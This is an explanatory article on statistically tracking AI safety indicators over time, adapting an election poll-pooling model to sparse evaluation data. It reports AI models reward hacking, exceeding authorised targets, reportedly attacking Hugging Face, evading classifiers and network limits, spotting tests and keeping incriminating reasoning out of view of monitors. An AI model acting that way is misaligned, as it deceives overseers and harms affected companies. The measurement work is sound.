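# Tracking noisy safety indicators across AI developers over time with sparse data

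## What a safety tracker estimates

AI developers, government institutes and independent testers publish figures on how safely AI models behave, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks, how often it refuses to help with a crime, and how far it could get in a cyberattack. A safety tracker is a statistical model that uses these figures to keep a running estimate of how safe each developer's models are and whether they are becoming more or less safe. The figures are few, they come from different tests, and chance plays a large part in each. If a tester finds one developer's model cheating on 12% of its tasks, and seventeen months later finds the same developer's current model cheating on 5%, a tracker should help judge whether the newer model is safer.

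A change in how often a developer's models cheat on a test may reflect a change in their safety. But another hundred tasks would probably have produced a different count, and the tester may have changed the test in the meantime. The newer model may also be better at recognising when it is being tested. Cheating is also only one of many behaviours that matter for safety.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, describes a similar case. It includes a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI built the test after its models attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* reproduces an exchange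 in which a critic objected that low rates of cheating are not the same thing as alignment. An OpenAI researcher agreed, but still held that Astra is in a real sense more aligned than Sol. Both can be right because they are talking about different quantities.

### Readings and the state behind them

An indicator is a quantity that someone tracks because it bears on safety, such as the share of tasks in which a model cheats. Cheating here means what researchers call reward hacking: obtaining a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, for instance by copying the expected answers of an automated test into the program. A reading is one published measurement of an indicator, for one model, by one evaluator, at one date. The 12% and the 5% are readings. The underlying state is the true value of the indicator, which nobody sees directly. For a cheating rate, it is the share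 the evaluator would find after running the model on an endless supply of tasks of the same sort. (Whether a state of that kind exists, and holds still long enough to measure, is an assumption and not a fact.)

The tracker uses Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the state and revises them as readings arrive. The probabilities before a reading are called the prior, and those after it are called the posterior. Suppose every cheating rate from 0% to 100% starts out equally likely, and an AI model then cheats on 1 task out of 10. Bayes' rule reweights each candidate rate by how probable that result would be if the rate were true. The result is quite likely at a rate of 10% and nearly impossible at 80%, so 10% gains weight and 80% loses almost all of its weight. The posterior has an average of about 17%. Its 95% credible interval, the range that holds the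 true rate with 95% probability given the data and the statistical model, runs from about 2% to about 41%. The average is above the observed 10% because the prior gave high rates as much weight as low ones, and ten tasks are too few to outweigh it.

Each posterior serves as the prior for the next reading. Researchers already evaluate language models this way on a small scale. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that updates the posterior after every output and tests next the prompt whose outcome is least certain. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) applies priors and credible intervals to a model's underlying success rate, and proposes declaring no winner when two intervals overlap. This rule sensibly discourages reading too much into small gaps, but it is strict, because two intervals can overlap a little while the probability of a real difference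 is still above 95%. A tracker can compute that probability directly.

Priors also matter in the argument over Astra. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Sol and Astra came out less than two months apart, plausibly from similar training setups, so OpenAI would have had to fix serious reward hacking in very little time. In Bayesian terms, this supports a prior under which the state changes little in two months, and anyone who holds that prior should want more than one good reading before giving it up. The argument is legitimate, but it rests on a guess about how OpenAI trained the two models.

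### Four kinds of indicator

Dangerous capabilities are the hazardous things a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit them. In a typical measurement, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A higher score means a greater hazard. Scores tend to err on the low side because testers can fail to elicit an ability that the model has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, accordingly describes most AI risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating the worst case.

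Behavioural tendencies, or propensities, are what a model does when nobody is pushing it to misbehave. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that capability tests show what harm is possible, while judging how likely the harm is requires a measure of the system's propensity to use its capabilities. A model that could break into a server but never does so without permission has a high capability and a low tendency. Cheating rates measure tendency, as does a figure in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report of test results published with that model. During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

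Safeguard strength is how well trained refusals, input and output filters, and monitors prevent a model from producing harmful results. A tracker that followed only the average refusal rate would miss a harmful request that the model almost never refuses, and an attacker needs only one such request. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* reports a 0.9 probability that, for at least one request, the tested model responds safely less than 2% of the time.

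Company practices are indicators of the organisation rather than of any model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gives nine companies letter grades in areas such as safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, and no company gets above a C- for existential safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the developers' written safety policies in percentages. One policy gets 25% for outside validation of its risk models, because only an internal advisory group approves them. Scores like these have no sample size, so their error comes from the graders' judgement. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between what companies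 publish and what they do.

These indicators can move in different directions within a single release, as they did with Astra. Its capability rose on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, where OpenAI reports 100% for Astra against 78.5% for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a stronger safeguard, describing Astra as much harder to jailbreak (to talk out of its refusals) than Sol. Astra showed less tendency to misbehave, drawing roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But another safeguard, monitorability, weakened, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

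The last two may also be connected. If the system that raises the flags relies partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the fall in flags could reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. OpenAI's other alignment tests are evidence that this doesn't explain the whole fall. Still, "has it become safer?" has no single answer, so a tracker has to start with a separate estimate for each indicator.

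### Jackman's model for pooling polls

The statistical method comes from election polling. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), Simon Jackman studied the 2004 Australian federal election, in which the governing Coalition faced the Labor Party. Between mid-June and election day on 9 October, five organisations published 66 polls, with over 72,000 interviews in total. Their estimates of the Coalition's share of the two-party vote ran from 42% to 54%, a wider range than the actual results of all 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between the polling organisations accounted for 41% of the variation.

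Part of the problem was that the polls were too small. A typical media poll had 1,000 to 1,500 respondents, and Jackman calculated that a poll would need about 65,000 for a 95% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. Pooling polls reduces the random error. In his example, one poll of 1,400 respondents puts the Coalition at 53% and another of 2,500 puts it at 50%. Weighting them by their precision gives a combined estimate of 51.1%, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.6 and 2.0 for the separate polls. But pooling doesn't reduce a bias that the polls share. If both lean the same way, the combined estimate does too, and its smaller margin of error makes it look more accurate than it is.

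Jackman's model deals with chance, bias and change over time together, in two equations. In words:

reading = state + house effect + sampling error

state today = state yesterday + a small random change

The first equation is the observation model, yᵢ = αₜ + δⱼ + εᵢ, where yᵢ is the result of poll i, αₜ is the Coalition's true support on day t, δⱼ is the house effect of polling organisation j (the consistent amount by which its polls run high or low), and εᵢ is the sampling error, whose typical size follows from the number of respondents. The second is the trend model, αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + ηₜ, where the daily change ηₜ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ω. Jackman estimated ω from the polls, together with true support and the house effects.

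The trend model allows an estimate for a day without a poll because each day's estimate uses the polls before and after it. Jackman had 66 polls over 114 days. For the day when the government called the election, the posterior estimate of Coalition support was 50.6%, with a 95% interval from 48.2% to 52.6%. The Coalition then won 52.7%, and Jackman concluded that most of its gain of about two points had come in the opening weeks.

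A trend model needs readings to estimate the state with any precision. *State-space modelling of the Australian 2007 federal election* (2017), a replication of Jackman's later work on that election, began with a version that used no polls, only the 2004 and 2007 results and an assumed daily change of 0.25 points. Those small changes add up over the more than three years between the elections, and halfway through, the estimate is uncertain by roughly eight points in either direction.

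### From voters to models

A safety tracker uses published figures (the readings), such as a cheating rate, to estimate the true rate for a developer's current model (the state). The sampling error in a reading depends on the number of tasks, which is often far smaller than the number of people in a poll.

The house effect covers everything an evaluator does in its own way, from choosing tasks to defining cheating. The counting method alone can change the measured rate a great deal. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, describes finding cheats either by checking the runs with suspiciously high scores or by reading every run. METR read every run for three groups of tasks and found far more cases, because many attempts at cheating fail and never produce a high score. For the same model, an evaluator who counts attempts will publish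 a higher rate than one who counts successes. The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints a METR table in which the rate is 80% under the original instructions, 70% when the prompt asks the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asks for methods the task's designer likely intended. For comparison, the largest house effect Jackman found among his pollsters was 5.7 points.

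A developer's state also changes differently from an electorate's. Voters change their minds on different days, so a small daily drift describes an electorate fairly well. A model's trained weights stay the same until the developer replaces them, so the developer's state changes mostly in steps, at releases. Smaller shifts can happen between releases when the developer changes the instructions or filters around the model. For example, Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service than without them.

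One of the main weaknesses of the polling analogy is that safety indicators are measured much less often. Jackman had more than one poll every two days, whereas developers usually publish a system card once per release, and about seven months separate the two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index. With so few readings, the estimate depends much more on the trend model's assumptions.

The second weakness is worse. The election on 9 October 2004 revealed the Coalition's actual share, 52.74%, and Jackman fixed the end of his curve to it. Without that anchor, he writes, "the model unravels". If the Coalition's true support were one point higher throughout and every house effect one point lower, the expected poll readings would be exactly the same, so we could not tell the two cases apart however many polls we had.

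AI safety has no equivalent of an election result against which to check a tracker's estimates. The closest substitute is evidence from real use, such as Anthropic's monitoring figure or a study by the research group Transluce, cited by Rogero, which found severe cheating in nearly 2% of a set of real coding sessions. But monitors miss some cases and have their own house effects, and the two figures count different behaviours in different units. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack prove that a behaviour occurs outside tests but don't show how often. We also can't assume that the rate in tests matches the rate in use, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment.

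Without an anchor, a tracker is mainly useful for comparisons. If one evaluator applies the same test in the same way on two dates, its house effect is in both readings and cancels out of the difference. The change from 12% to 5% can therefore be more reliable than either number.

### The running example

The table below contains invented readings for three developers (A, B and C) from two evaluators (X and Y). Months are counted from the first reading. The count is the number of tasks on which the developer's current model cheated, out of the total in the test. Developer A's first and last rows are the 12% and 5% from the opening question.

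| Month | Developer | Evaluator | Cheating count (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | X | 12/100 |
| 3 | B | X | 18/100 |
| 5 | A | Y | 10/50 |
| 6 | B | Y | 13/50 |
| 9 | A | X | 8/100 |
| 10 | C | Y | 3/20 |
| 14 | A | Y | 6/50 |
| 15 | B | X | 10/100 |
| 17 | A | X | 5/100 |

Jackman could add house effects directly to percentages because the Coalition's support was never far from 50%. The rates here are so close to zero that addition can give impossible values. For example, a house effect of minus six points would turn 5% into minus 1%. The usual remedy is to work in log-odds, which for a rate p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). For the last row, p is 0.05, so the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and the log-odds are about −2.94. A rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower rates have negative log-odds with no lower limit.

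On the log-odds scale, any sum converts back into a rate between 0% and 100%. A house effect of −0.5 moves −2.94 to −3.44, which lowers the rate from about 5% to about 3.1%. The same effect lowers a rate of 50% to about 38%. This is usually more plausible than assuming that an evaluator is off by the same number of percentage points at every rate.

A reading of 0%, like Astra's, has no finite log-odds, so the tracker applies the log-odds scale to the underlying rate and keeps the readings as counts. The state plus the house effect gives the log-odds of p, the probability of cheating on each task, and the number of cheats in n tasks follows a binomial distribution. That distribution already includes sampling error, so there is no separate term for it. The tracker can then treat 0 out of 20 like any other reading, which a true rate of 5% would produce about a third of the time.

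## Choosing indicators and collecting readings

A count such as 12 cheats in 100 tasks is of little use to a tracker unless someone repeats the test on later models and on other developers' models. Few evaluators do this, so most published safety figures can't form a series. Trackers can save work by deciding which indicators are worth following before they collect any readings.

### What makes an indicator trackable

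An indicator needs a fixed definition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, includes two tests of "hallucination", in which a language model presents false information as fact. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp has a hallucination rate of 5.3% on a test that asks models to summarise news articles. The closely related DeepSeek V3.2 has a rate of 82% on AA-Omniscience, which asks 6,000 knowledge questions and lets the model decline to answer. A tracker that put both figures in one series would falsely show a sharp rise in hallucination.

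Evaluators also have to repeat the same test and cover the same developers each time. The top models on the summarising test had rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in one year and 1.8% to 5.4% in the next. Stanford HAI points out that the second list contains different models, so we can't tell from the higher rates whether any developer got worse.

An indicator must have room to move in both directions. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that monitors AI risks, found that the top score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities (part of the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark) rose from 55.4 to 91.7 within a year. The scale ends at 100, so the score can rise by at most another 8.3 points, however much more dangerous the models become.

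Finally, someone should explain how the indicator relates to harm, in enough detail that others can dispute the explanation. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of an "evaluation gap": "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026).

It is hard to meet all of these conditions for long. A test that has stayed the same for two years gives a good series, but by then models may score close to the maximum, or developers may have trained them on its questions. The best compromise is probably to run the old test and its replacement on several of the same models before dropping the old one. The tracker can then estimate how much scores on the two tests differ.

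### One indicator of each kind

Among indicators of dangerous capabilities, the vulnerability test meets most of the criteria. Its definition is fixed, Concordia runs it on several developers' models, and it is clearly linked to harm, since attackers break into computers by exploiting vulnerabilities. However, its scores have almost no room left to rise. CyBench, a set of exercises in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, had more room when Concordia measured it, with the top score rising from 25 to 40 over the same year. A tracker could follow both, but scores on tests like these eventually reach their ceiling, as Astra's already has on ExploitBench.

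One possible indicator of behavioural tendencies is OpenAI's test of whether a model facing an impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The link to harm is unusually direct, because OpenAI built the test after its models had attacked a real company. OpenAI ran the same test on two successive models, but the test covers no other developer. Once a model scores 0%, later scores can only stay the same or get worse. A rise would still be important, but if the next three models all score 0%, the test can't show whether they would differ under stronger temptation.

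StrongREJECT is a reasonable indicator of safeguard strength. Concordia's version measures how well a model's refusals hold up against 31 jailbreak methods. In Concordia's first report, 40% of models scored above 80 (higher is safer) and 20% scored below 60, so scores could rise or fall. Because the list of attacks is fixed, developers can train a model to resist those 31 methods while attackers invent others, and a rising score would then be evidence only about old attacks. Scores depend heavily on the attacks used. On AILuminate, another safety benchmark, several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but Stanford HAI reports that every model tested did worse once the testers added jailbreaks.

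Company practices are easier to cover widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies one set of criteria to the written safety policies of twelve developers. Scores have plenty of room to rise, since a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. The problem is the link to harm, since a higher score may only mean a better-written document. According to the same evaluation, many commitments are so vague that outsiders can hardly predict a company's decisions from them or check whether it kept its word.

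### Who publishes readings

System cards are detailed, but developers choose the tests and can change or drop them between releases. OpenAI usefully ran its new test on the older Sol as well as on Astra, which produced two comparable readings at once. A developer that uses each new method only on its newest model will never have a series of comparable readings.

Among government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute has results in cyber and autonomy going back to 2023. For example, it found that models complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% in late 2023. Its summary charts track the best model so far, which suits an institute that wants to know how large the hazard has become, but they don't show where each developer stands.

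Several independent organisations run trackers. The AI Dashboard, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first for safety among leading models because it had the lowest score on a risk index. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a newer tracker, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December with 17 benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute grades company practices.

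| Source | How often | Developers covered | Does the test stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Usually once per release | One per card | Only if the developer keeps it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Repeatedly since 2023 | Several, but charts follow the best model | Cyber tasks keep the same four difficulty levels |
| Concordia AI | Reports named by quarter | 15 at launch | New version in July 2026 |
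| Center for AI Safety | As new models come out | Leading developers | Same tests for every model |
| Gray Swan | First results in December 2026 | Several | Too new to judge |
| Future of Life Institute | About seven months between the last two editions | Nine | Reviewers' judgement can shift |

### Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia's platform is the closest thing in AI safety to a regular opinion poll. It started with a report for the third quarter of 2025 and followed models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers four risk domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

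In each domain, Concordia gives a model a Capability Score and a Safety Score, both based on benchmarks. The biological capability tests include troubleshooting laboratory protocols and planning DNA cloning, and the safety tests measure how often the model refuses harmful questions. For loss of control, Concordia relies partly on MASK, a test of honesty, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Dishonesty is a reasonable warning sign, but it is a very indirect measure of loss of control.

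A Risk Index then combines the two scores, so that a capable model with weak safeguards gets a high value. A single number is convenient for a headline, but a tracker needs to show which score changed. Suppose a simple index multiplies a model's capability by the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse. A model with a capability of 60% that fails to refuse 20% of these requests gets 0.12. The index rises to 0.18 if capability increases to 90%, but also if capability stays at 60% and the model fails to refuse 30% of the requests. Because a stronger model and weaker safeguards can produce the same rise, a tracker should record the separate benchmark results and leave the index out.

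The first report found record Risk Indices in all four domains. Over a year, the record rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. A record can never fall, so it gives little information about developers whose models are getting safer. It also tends to rise by chance alone as Concordia tests more models. If ten models each have a true score of 50% on a test of 100 questions, the best result among them will average about 58%. With forty such models, it will average about 61%.

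The results for separate model families are more useful than a single line for the whole industry, which would have hidden the differences between them. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. Grok's index for loss of control rose sharply, as did Hunyuan's for biological risk.

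Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were also far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Four models beat human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models outperform experts with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting. Refusals had not kept up with capability. On the biological questions in SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful prompts, but only 15% did so on SOSBench-Bio, so an evaluator's view of the industry's safeguards would have depended on which test they used.

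Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, gives two later results. The report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. On 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

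The largest rise in the first report was 50% in a year, so a severalfold rise is surprising. Much more capable models came out in 2026 and may account for most of it, but the platform changed at the same time, and the new indices alone can't separate the two causes. Running both versions on a few unchanged models would separate them, because any gap between a model's two scores must come from the platform or from chance. Without that comparison, a tracker should treat version 2.0 as a new evaluator with its own house effect.

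### How few readings share a test

Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results developers had reported for seven leading models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Mistral 3 Large, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, but only five of the 63 possible results on nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, one was for GPT-5.2 and one was for Mistral 3 Large.

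Two models can be compared directly only if both have results on the same test. Seven models make 21 pairs, so nine tests could provide 189 comparisons, but the five published results provide at most one. Mistral's only result can match at most one of Claude's three. GPT-5.2's only result was on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks that no other developer in the group reported, so a tracker that relied on these developers would have one StrongREJECT reading and nothing to compare it with.

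Stanford HAI notes that developers do run internal evaluations and alignment tests but rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks, so gaps in the table don't mean that they neglect safety. A company could publish extensive safety results and still have an empty column. Because comparable evidence is scarce, Concordia ran StrongREJECT on every developer's models itself.

Cheating is no better covered. OpenAI, METR, Anthropic and Transluce measured different behaviours in different settings. Only Sol and Astra were given the same test, so these figures show whether cheating rose or fell for one developer over less than two months, but can't be used to rank developers.

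The invented readings for developers A, B and C overlap more, since evaluators X and Y both tested A and B. But only Y tested C, in a single test of 20 tasks, so all the tracker's information about how C compares with the others comes from that test.

### What outside testers can't see

Independent trackers could fill many of these gaps, but their tests are limited by the access they have. An evaluator who buys access like any other customer gets the model together with the developer's filters and instructions. When a harmful request fails, the evaluator often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, and can't find out what the model would do without the filter. Access to full records of what a model did also matters. METR found failed attempts at cheating by reading every run, which an evaluator who sees only final answers can't do.

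Developers can grant deeper access, but they decide who gets it and on what terms. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in December 2025 that more companies were arranging outside evaluations of their models' risks, but described external reviews as "far from independent". Gray Swan, which tests models for developers as well as for the public, says much of the leading labs' evaluation data remains private. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the institute's survey for its summer 2026 index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

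Overall disclosure has also declined. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford HAI reproduces, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The main gaps are in training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release.

If a model's weights are openly published, anyone with enough computing power can run it without the developer's filters and keep the exact version for later tests. A tracker may therefore have much more evidence of bad behaviour in open models than in closed ones, even if the open models are no less safe.

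### The record for every reading

Someone who collects readings should write down how the evaluator produced each one, because the details are often impossible to reconstruct a year later. The table shows a full record for the first invented reading, in which developer A's model cheated on 12 of 100 tasks.

| What to record | Invented entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | A-2, dated release, high effort | Some models let users choose how long they work on an answer |
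| Test version | X's cheating test, version 1.0 | Concordia's indices changed version in July 2026 |
| Tools | Code editor, no internet | A model without internet access can't look up answers |
| Safeguards on or off | Off | Sol's 48% applies without production safeguards |
| Number of trials | 100 tasks, one attempt each | 0 out of 20 is much weaker evidence than 0 out of 2,000 |
| Scoring rule | Every attempt to cheat counts | Counting only successes gives a lower rate |
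| Test date | Month 0 | The trend model needs the date of the behaviour |
| Publication date | Month 2 | Shows what anyone could have known at the time |
| Who paid | X, from its own funds | The payer may influence which tests run and which results come out |

A test with 20 tasks and five attempts at each has 100 trials, but it gives less information about new tasks than 100 different tasks would. The record should therefore give the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each, along with both the count and the percentage of cheats.

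The test date and the publication date have separate uses. If a tester examines a model in March and publishes in September, the reading belongs in March on the tracker's curve, even if the developer has since replaced the model. The publication date matters when someone checks the tracker's past estimates, because an estimate made in June could not have used that reading.

The payer's name often doesn't show all of an evaluator's commercial ties. Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control, but it also carries out private evaluations for the labs whose models it ranks. This is a reason to record commercial ties next to the payer's name, though it doesn't prove bias, and the company has published a conflict-of-interest policy. If a source leaves out any of these details, the entry should be "unknown", because a plausible guess will look like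 a fact to the next person who uses the data.

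## Working out the error of each reading

A full record of a reading contains most of what we need to estimate its error. The error has several causes: a test has a limited number of tasks, many of the tasks resemble each other, the model's responses vary from run to run, the software around the model affects its behavior, and the people or programs marking the results make mistakes. Published error bars typically account only for the limited number of tasks, so they are often too narrow.

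### Too few trials

In month 10, evaluator Y found developer C's model cheating on 3 of 20 tasks, or 15%. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the model's true cheating rate is a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of cheats plus one and the number of honest runs plus one, here 4 and 18. The 95% credible interval runs from about 5% to 36%.

Most published error bars use a normal approximation instead, which is the measured rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where n is the number of tasks. For 3 out of 20, this gives an interval from −0.6% to 30.6%. The lower end is impossible and the upper end is too low. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a symmetrical bell curve. Twenty results are too few for this when the rate is near zero, because the count can't fall below zero but can easily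 be several times its expected value.

When a model cheats in 0 out of 20 runs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator had proved that the model never cheats. If the true rate is 5%, this result is common enough that the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 64% of tests of this size.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but many safety readings are close to zero, where the formula is least accurate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the formula that gives 5.2% to 36.0% for developer C. A tracker that stores readings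 as counts avoids the problem.

### Related tasks

The binomial distribution assumes that the results of different tasks are independent. But evaluators often write several versions of one task or take several tasks from the same codebase, and a model that cheats on one version will probably cheat on the others. The within-family correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results are within a family of related tasks. It is 0 if results from the same family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if they are always the same.

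Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each family. Suppose a test has 100 tasks in 20 families of five, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the test gives as much information as about 45 independent tasks (100/2.2).

If evaluator X's test has this structure, developer A's first reading of 12 out of 100 should count as roughly 5.5 out of 45.5. Its credible interval widens from 7–20% to about 5.5–25%. The effect on the comparison with A's last reading, 5 out of 100, is also large. With independent tasks, the probability that the cheating rate really fell is about 96%. With the correction, it is about 87%. (If X used the same families both times, their difficulty partly cancels out and the probability is higher.)

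Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much damage clustering does in a real test. A small language model solved sets of 100 school mathematics problems, written by filling different names and numbers into templates. The number of problems stayed the same while the number of templates fell:

| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | How often ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score |
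|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

Here ρ was about 0.74. It was only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Since ρ varies this much, a tracker shouldn't copy a value from an unrelated test.

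The best way to estimate ρ is from task-by-task results for earlier models on the same test. Qiu found that results from ten earlier coding systems predicted the extra error for a typical new system to within 3% when the tasks came from at least two projects, and that results from three systems predicted it nearly as well. The results of a single test with very few families aren't enough to estimate ρ. When all 40 tasks came from one project, a standard method that resamples whole projects produced intervals that never contained the true score, because it had only one project to resample. If an evaluator publishes only the total, the tracker has to assume a range for ρ and show how much the answer depends on it.

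Clustering also matters for some estimates but not others. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) separates ordinary sampling error from an error that related questions share. The paper proves that the shared error cancels out when someone uses a random subset of a benchmark to estimate the score on the whole benchmark. It doesn't cancel out when the aim is to learn how a model behaves on other tasks of the same kind, which is usually the goal of safety tracking.

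### Random model output

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may cheat on a task in one run but not in another. If an evaluator runs 100 different tasks once each, the binomial error already includes this randomness.

The design effect also applies to repeated attempts at the same tasks, with each task treated as a family of attempts. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of 20 tasks, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.6. The design effect is 3.4, so the 100 attempts are worth about 29 independent trials. Even unlimited attempts at these 20 tasks would be worth only 20/0.6, or about 33. An evaluator can estimate the correlation by repeating a sample of tasks and comparing the variation between attempts at the same task with the variation between tasks.

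An attacker can keep asking, so an evaluator may report how often a safeguard fails at least once in 16 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 56%. The correction for clustering is less reliable for these scores. When Qiu applied it to the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, the corrected 95% intervals for the sets built from ten templates contained the true value only 76% of the time.

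### Agent software and settings

Many safety tests run a model as an agent, using tools and taking many steps to finish a task. The agent software, often called a scaffold or harness, gives the model its tools, keeps track of earlier steps and turns the model's output into actions. The same model can get different results on the same tasks with different scaffolds.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs of 54 models with 13 kinds of agent software. The runs came from nine benchmarks, including coding, web browsing and customer service. Each run either succeeded or failed, and a statistical model on the log-odds scale divided the variation in results among its possible sources:

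| Source of variation | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Differences in difficulty between tasks in a benchmark | 33% |
| Differences between benchmarks | 26% |
| Random output and other unexplained variation | 24% |
| Agent software that helps on some tasks more than others | 5% |
| Lasting differences between models | 3% |
| Overall differences between kinds of agent software | 2% |
| Other combinations of these factors | 7% |

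The 3% for models doesn't mean that we can't tell them apart. When every model takes the same tasks, a hard task lowers all their scores and has little effect on their order. What can change the order is agent software that suits one model better than another. Hardy and colleagues calculate the reliability of a ranking on one benchmark as follows:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, S is the variance from models working better with some kinds of agent software than others, and R is the remaining variation. If the evaluator uses t tasks and s kinds of agent software, T/t and R/(t × s) shrink towards zero as t grows, but S/s stays the same. More tasks therefore can't remove the error that comes from testing with only one or two kinds of software.

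On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the reliability of the model ranking was 0.148, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

These figures give some idea of the possible error, but the shares for cheating could be quite different, because the figures are for success at ordinary tasks and each benchmark used only two or three kinds of agent software. In the full analysis, the standard deviation of the model-software effect was 0.36 in log-odds. If cheating varied as much, a model with an average rate of 12% could have a rate anywhere from about 6% to 22% with a particular kind of software. Running more tasks would not narrow this range.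 A tracker can include this effect as an extra random term in the log-odds. To estimate its size, an evaluator needs to run several models with at least two kinds of software on the same tasks.

Settings need the same treatment. A tracker should count a model at high reasoning effort and the same model at minimal effort as two models, as Hardy and colleagues do. If an evaluator always uses the same software, the software's average effect across all models is part of that evaluator's house effect. If the tracker is measuring how a complete product behaves, the developer's own software is part of that product. In Hardy and colleagues' study, rankings of complete systems had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994.

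### Mistakes by the judge

Someone, or some program, has to decide whether each run counts as cheating or each answer as harmful. A judge can raise a false alarm or miss a real case. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

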